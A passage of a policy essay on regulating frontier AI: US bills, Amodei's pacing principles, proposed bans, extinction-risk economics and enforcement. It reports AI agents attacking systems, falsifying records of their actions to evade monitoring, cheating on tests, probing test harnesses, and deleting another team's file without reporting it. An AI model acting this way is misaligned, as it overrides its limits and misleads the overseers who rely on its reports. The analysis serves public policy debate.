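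The July attack exposes a weakness in these laws. The EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, but most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. It counts a model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack, even though regulators need to hear about near misses of this kind.

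Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that California and New York law already require published safety frameworks and reports on the risks of frontier models. It proposes that federal law add regular reports on a company's overall level of risk and require each developer to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

### The Thune–Klobuchar plan

The plan that Senators Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating with Senator Ted Cruz would have done more than these state laws. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that it would create a "duty of care", requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US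 Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This resembles the British approach, since the company would have to justify its precautions.

The government could also have blocked the release of some models, and a company could have challenged the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. If officials had to persuade a judge before a block took effect, the company might release the model while the case continued. If the company instead had to sue to lift a block, an official's mistake could keep a safe model off the market for months.

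The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed this in a letter to Senate leaders that Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and many other groups signed. The groups asked Congress for binding safety standards set by government rather than the companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. Without that freedom, a weak federal law could leave California with less protection than it already has.

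Thune was more open to legislation than Trump. He said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*), and later told Axios that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). But by the end of September, Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. Cruz said that the negotiators did not yet have bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

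Other members of Congress put forward stronger proposals in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to obtain approval before it released an advanced model.
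- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and rely on independent organisations to check the companies.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve.

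Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That would be too late if Dario Amodei is right that dangerous groups of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The bill partly addresses this worry by giving the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any of these bills, and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto is possible but unlikely (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

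### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants rules that control the speed of AI development as well as its safety precautions. He calls this "pacing the frontier". In September he justified it by citing the July attack and the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. He said this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

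He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so extra time is now more useful. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a slowdown is for, although it assumes that companies would spend the time on safety.

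In November he proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk is unacceptable, the government can block a model's release, internal use or training.
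3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.
5. Government limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, explains that a model above a certain level of capability could not go ahead without a matching improvement in safety and security.

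The first two principles would close the gap that the July attack exposed, because they apply to internal models. The power to block a model also addresses much of Dave Karpf's earlier objection that evaluators would be weak without government penalties behind them. Stanton quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single careless company could endanger the public. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. He runs one of these companies himself. According to Newsweek, Representative Thomas Massie responded that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

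Anthropic has voluntarily adopted weaker versions of some of these measures. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Parekh reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

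### How much time the rules would gain

The waiting period is one of the few AI proposals whose effect someone has tried to calculate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by his research group, the AI Futures Project, that estimates when AI will be able to do all AI research and when it will be able to do nearly all office work. The table gives the median delay from each measure.

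| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The results for the longer wait assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. That coverage is generous, since Amodei's version includes only significant improvements. All the estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting period would gain only months, while Amodei thinks developers would need an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. The fifth principle, the least developed of the five,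 would have to provide most of the remaining time.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how a government would carry it out. He expects politicians to attempt it eventually, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. Amodei would tie AI progress to evidence of safety, whereas Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to measure, but it would slow careful and careless companies alike, and it would not directly reward a company for making its models safer. Amodei's approach would reward safety, but only if officials could tell whether a model was safe enough. Lifland doubts that officials could do this without making disputed judgements, given the current science. He still thinks government should have the power to block models, because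 he trusts companies even less than government to weigh the public's interests against their own.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to change the 60-day waiting period so that it begins only when the public can use the model. As AdamYedidia (2026) summarises his argument in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, releasing a powerful model to the public is risky, but using it to build its successor is riskier, so a company that is not confident enough to release a model should not use it to build the next one.

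Patel's rule would prevent companies from racing to develop models in secret, without outside scrutiny. But it would also give them a reason to release models early, which can be the greater risk. A model might be dangerous in public because terrorists could ask it for help with a pathogen, yet be fairly safe in the hands of a few supervised researchers. Giving outside evaluators access would provide some of the same scrutiny without that danger.

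### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports much of Amodei's programme but rejects the optimism behind it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he does not think careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

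This criticism identifies a real gap. Amodei gives good reasons to think that developers' choices affect the size of the risk, but it doesn't follow that any choice open to them would make the risk very small. Similarly, good maintenance makes an old aircraft safer but may not make it safe enough to carry passengers.

Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". A successful company with high safety standards is meant to put pressure on its rivals to match them. As evidence, Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

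Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade-off, especially as Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence the others. The recruitment story suggests that rivals copy some practices, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic has accelerated AI. Without comparing the two effects, nobody can tell whether the strategy has reduced the total risk.

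The two men agree on more of the law than this dispute suggests. Mowshowitz strongly supports leaving states free to regulate frontier models and keeping developers liable for harm. He also agrees that liability alone is not enough, because the incentives are misaligned, and that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions despite competition from China.

Lifland takes a similar position. He supports Amodei's requirements for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate the agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. In the terms of the British test, Amodei believes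 that good rules can make the danger tolerable while development continues, which Lifland believes will not be possible for years.

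## The case for banning what cannot be shown to be safe

Pacing would slow AI development while safety work caught up. Supporters of prohibition think nobody should build superintelligence at any speed until someone can show it is safe. They argue that it could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to prevent this. If they are right, doing nothing would leave humanity exposed, and ordinary safety rules would reduce the danger without removing it, when people might not survive even one failure.

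In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say they expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, so the goals that emerge may differ from the ones they intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured humans who sought energy-rich food, yet humans later invented calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival could take the resources people need to live, and its developers would not get a second attempt.

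*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the same institute, holds that a much weaker claim is enough. It argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, because governments take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI outperformed humans at every task. These estimates are opinions that nobody can check against a record of past catastrophes. But the argument does not require certainty that superintelligence would be fatal.

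Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, and they cite current models as evidence. Users can still trick these models into ignoring their safeguards, and the models sometimes cheat or lie despite their developers' efforts. Companies that cannot solve these easier problems seem unlikely to solve the harder ones in time. This is a good reason to ban superintelligence until methods improve, but not to ban it permanently, since nobody has proved that a safe superintelligence is impossible.

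In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for stopping AI development earlier. He worries about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, because people have that combination and such systems could replace them. He would still allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can far exceed human ability without being general or acting on its own.

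Aguirre's case applies to obedient AI as well as disobedient AI. An obedient system could put enormous power in the hands of a few companies or frighten a rival state into war, so proof that a system follows instructions would not satisfy him. The line he proposes has become harder to draw since he wrote, because agents like those that attacked Hugging Face already combine a good deal of autonomy and generality.

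### Who has to prove what

Under liability, victims must show that a product harmed them. Under British safety law, a company may operate but is expected to justify any precaution it leaves out. A conditional ban puts a heavier burden on the developer, who must show that a system is safe before building it. This difference matters most when there is too little evidence to tell whether a system is dangerous, because the developer could then go ahead under liability but not under a ban.

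The best-known proposal for a conditional ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it.

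The demand for consensus is weaker than a demand for guaranteed safety. Scientists broadly agree that airliners are safe without proof that none will crash. But they reached that agreement after decades of flights and accidents, whereas the Statement would require it before anyone builds a superintelligence. The demand for public support is separate from safety, since voters could refuse a system that every scientist trusted. At present they would probably refuse. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' polling, 64 per cent agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent preferred the status quo.

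| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, with strong public support |
| Aguirre | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once | Enough scientific understanding and capacity to govern it, and a deliberate decision by humanity as a whole |
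| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Perhaps years of success on alignment problems, consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and some of its precursors | Nothing, unless Congress changes the law |

A conditional ban could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Amodei argues that researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of 2023. If he is right, researchers restricted to today's models might never learn enough about more powerful ones. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt might last decades.

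Supporters of a ban also doubt that AI could shorten the wait by doing the safety research itself. Early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and systems that are capable enough may already be dangerous. AI's recent successes in mathematics make the doubt about capability look weaker. Trust is still a problem, because computers can reliably check a mathematical proof, but nobody can check as reliably whether a new training method produces safe goals.

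### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as any system that outdoes people at most mental tasks or in most fields, or any system that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human ability, so the definition seems to have narrowed.

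Such a ban is still hard to apply. A regulator would need a list of human tasks and a way to count them. A developer might not know that a model could overthrow a government until after training it.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the ban could cover existing models, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions in July.

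A separate pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, roughly the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

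When the pause ends therefore depends on administrative steps, and no one would have to show that the paused systems were safe. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving the department understaffed, while one who disliked it could end it by staffing the department quickly and issuing weak rules.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

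Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won control, but many of them want milder rules, and Trump could veto a ban. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these dangers, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill, and asked for "a more measured approach".

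### The Public Citizen lawsuit

Seven weeks later, on 12 November, the Alliance joined the consumer group Public Citizen and two other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

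The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair competition, which the state's attorney general used against OpenAI four days later. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the danger. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' complaint also describes developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as unlawful in themselves. No court had yet ruled on the claims.

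The suit seeks the same result as a ban, but it does not require the companies to show that their models are safe. The nonprofits have to show that the companies are breaking the law. Part of their evidence is what executives have said, such as Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". A prediction is weak evidence that present conduct is illegal, and executives may stop making such statements if they help to lose lawsuits. The documented break-ins are better evidence, but a judge could respond to them by ordering the companies to improve security. Using a law on business practices to stop an entire line of research would be a large step for one state court.

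### The Delaney Clause

The United States has tried an absolute safety standard before. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that new food additives were safe. Representative James Delaney of New York secured a clause that barred any additive found in tests to cause cancer in people or animals, with no exception for tiny doses.

The clause was workable while chemists could detect only fairly large traces. As their instruments improved from parts per million to parts per billion and beyond, they found carcinogens in foods that had seemed free of them. The clause could now apply to more foods, even though those foods had not become more dangerous.

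In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because rats that ate large amounts developed bladder tumours. Congress blocked the ban within months and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the mechanism that caused the tumours in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

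The FDA also tried to permit two dyes with estimated lifetime cancer risks of one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. Public Citizen sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court held that the version of the clause for colourings allowed no exception, however small the risk.

The Delaney clause covered pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food. For residues on raw food, another law let regulators weigh risks against benefits. The strict standard could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while an older, more dangerous one stayed in use. A National Research Council committee called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987.

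In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm from total exposure, for both raw and processed food. Regulators have generally taken this to mean a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about one in a million. The clause still governs additives. The FDA relied on it in January 2025 to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, although it said that the dye causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans.

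Evaluators are getting better at testing AI models, as chemists did at testing food. If the law banned every model in which evaluators detected some capacity to deceive, it would ban more models each year even if the models became no more dangerous. The precursor clause in the Sanders–Casar bill has this weakness, and Congress could correct it by specifying how much of a dangerous ability a model may have.

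The history is a much weaker argument against a ban on superintelligence itself. A trace of a weak carcinogen does little harm, so insisting on none was excessive. But supporters of prohibition object to a risk that many of them put at 10 per cent or more. Even the relaxed standard of 1996, with its limit of one in a million, would forbid that, as it would any system with a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone.

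### How much extinction risk could be worth taking

Food regulators can set such a low limit because one more pesticide brings modest benefits, but superintelligence might bring enormous ones. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024) calculates how much risk those benefits could justify.

In the first version of the model, AI raises consumption by g = 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a chance δ of human extinction. Society chooses the number of years T that maximises expected well-being:

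e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first part is the chance of surviving T years. The second is the well-being, u, that people get from consumption that has grown from its starting level c₀. Death counts as zero. Jones finds that society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ. In the United States that value is about 6 today, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 by common estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them.

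In Jones's model, how long society should use AI depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich they are. Suppose the yearly extinction risk is 1 per cent. If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having taken a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not use AI at all in either case. Jones says these risk figures are made up, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them.

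The second version of the model treats extinction as a one-time risk when society adopts AI. It shows why even infinite wealth might not justify much danger. When γ is 2, the well-being from consumption c is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where today's consumption is 1. People are at 6 today and can never get above 7. Someone who gambled 6 to reach 7 should accept at most a one in seven chance of death, about 14 per cent. The acceptable risk falls to about 7 per cent in Jones's model because ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would bring people closer to 7 anyway.

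The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting under the model. In the columns with longer lives, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
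| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make the biggest difference when γ is 2 or 3, because the model trades life lost to extinction directly against life gained from medicine. On these figures, Scher and colleagues are right to reject a 10 per cent risk if superintelligence would only make people richer, but wrong if it would double life expectancy and nothing safer could.

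That last condition makes Aguirre's proposal important. If Tool AI could halve the death rate on its own, superintelligence would add only faster growth. With γ at 2, Jones's formula would then give an acceptable risk of about 4 per cent instead of 29. The medical argument for taking large risks therefore depends on whether cures require superintelligence, which nobody knows.

Jones also compares using AI with never using it, whereas most supporters of prohibition want to delay its use. If AI would lower the death rate by half a percentage point, a ten-year delay would reduce the average person's chance of living to see the benefit by about 5 percentage points. By this rough estimate, which ignores faster growth, a ten-year ban would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to below 5. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. A blog post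 that extends the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, originally misreported the best length for a pause because of a coding error. The corrected code, released in August 2025, supports a pause under some assumptions.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without better medicine. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's comparison also leaves out consent. A patient chooses to risk their own life, while an AI company would risk the lives of billions of people who had not agreed. His calculation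 also deliberately sets aside the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) makes a recommendation that people who disagree about a ban could still agree on. He starts from the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers use for the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if one gives no weight to future generations.

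### Enforcement and secrecy

Inspectors cannot directly observe how intelligent an AI system is, so a ban needs to limit something they can measure. Scher and colleagues would limit computing power through a treaty led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could continue using existing models, and the treaty would exempt safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

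Large secret projects would be hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make. But better algorithms could make the limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a developer could match a model at the forbidden level with a run too small to need approval.

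The treaty therefore also restricts research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. This is the least convincing part of the plan. A researcher with a new idea is much harder to find than a chip factory, and the small number of skilled people would matter less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

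Critics also fear that a government able to track chips and question researchers would abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling it. This comparison is fair if the ban works, but if a secret project succeeded anyway, the world could have both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

### Amodei's conditions for a pause

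Amodei would accept a pause only if it were verifiable and "truly global". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has similarly said he would support one if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Scher and colleagues largely agree with these conditions. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so their treaty requires inspections and worldwide enforcement.

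The two sides disagree about what companies should do until such a treaty exists. Casar objects to companies setting limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which he says no other industry may do. His side can also cite the companies' earlier promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Anthropic as saying in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards. The quoted promise depended on Anthropic's own safeguards and did not mention China.

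Amodei's conditions for a global pause are reasonable, but a company could cite them indefinitely while continuing to build AI. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and measures to build trust between governments, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Companies could help with the early stages now, for example by accepting inspections of their chips and helping to develop ways to verify how the chips are used. This would burden them far less than pausing, and without it nobody could verify the global pause that Amodei says he would accept.

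## Whether imperfect safety rules reduce risk or increase it

Until governments have a ban they can verify, any safety rule they adopt will leave some risk. A rule can still help if developers can make their models incrementally safer and the rule leads them to do so. There is good evidence that developers can do this, but much less that laws make them do it. A badly designed rule could also increase the risk.

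### How much AI models differ

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

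Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The table lists some of these models and the share of runs in which each cheated. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
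| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Google's three models also differed greatly, so differences in how careful companies are don't fully explain the gap.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a narrower range in July. It ran five OpenAI and Anthropic models 475 times each on hacking tasks, and they tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is.

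Developers have also made some models harder to misuse. AISI's experts have defeated the safeguards of every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. But they needed 40 times as long to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they did for a model released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations. These figures may now overstate the protection, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems.

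The value of such improvements depends on the kind of harm. If a company runs 1,000 agents on tasks like Gray Swan's, it should expect about 8 to cheat with the best model and 628 with the worst. For ordinary accidents, that is a large gain. But the gain may be small if a single failure is enough to cause the harm. If each run independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is still above 99.9 per cent.

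Partial improvements start to matter for irreversible harms once failures are already rare. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of failing disastrously in each run, and its users run it a million times. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. If the developer makes the failure ten times rarer, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Safety therefore comes in degrees even for these harms, but developers may have to make a great deal of progress before people are much safer.

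These test results show what developers can change, but they cannot be attributed to a law. Gray Swan is a private company. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Good results on one test do not guarantee good results on another. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's test, made more unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations than previous OpenAI models had.

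An imperfect rule can help overall but make some cases worse, as an experiment on instructions to AI models illustrates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But a regulator who looked only at the average would have missed that four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, and that some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the system that ran the test.

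### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Companies respond to rules more deliberately than models respond to instructions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* works out how a rule that seems harmless can lead two self-interested firms to produce a less safe product. One firm, the creator, builds a general-purpose AI. The other, the adapter, turns it into a product for a particular field, such as medicine. Events happen in this order:

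1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the adapter or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue. The creator will receive a share δ and the adapter the rest.
3. The creator builds the AI and brings its safety to a level β₀.
4. The adapter brings the safety of the finished product to β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀.
5. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms divide the money.

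Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, the product earns revenue equal to β₁, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The profits are

creator: δβ₁ − β₀²

adapter: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, each firm adds safety until further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

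Now suppose that the regulator requires the adapter, but not the creator, to reach 0.49, which is below the 0.5 the firms were already reaching. The creator now knows that the law will make the adapter reach 0.49 even if the creator adds no safety, so it adds none. The adapter has to provide all the safety itself, at a cost of about 0.240, and stays in business because its revenue of 0.245 just covers this. The product's safety falls to 0.49, while the creator's profit rises to 0.245.

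Without the rule, the creator would lose money by adding no safety, because the adapter would stop at 0.25 and the two would have less revenue to share. The rule protects the creator from that loss by forcing the adapter to make up the difference.

The table compares several rules, using the paper's formulas and an equal split of revenue throughout.

| Minimum safety level | Creator adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
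|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the adapter | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the adapter | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the creator, 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

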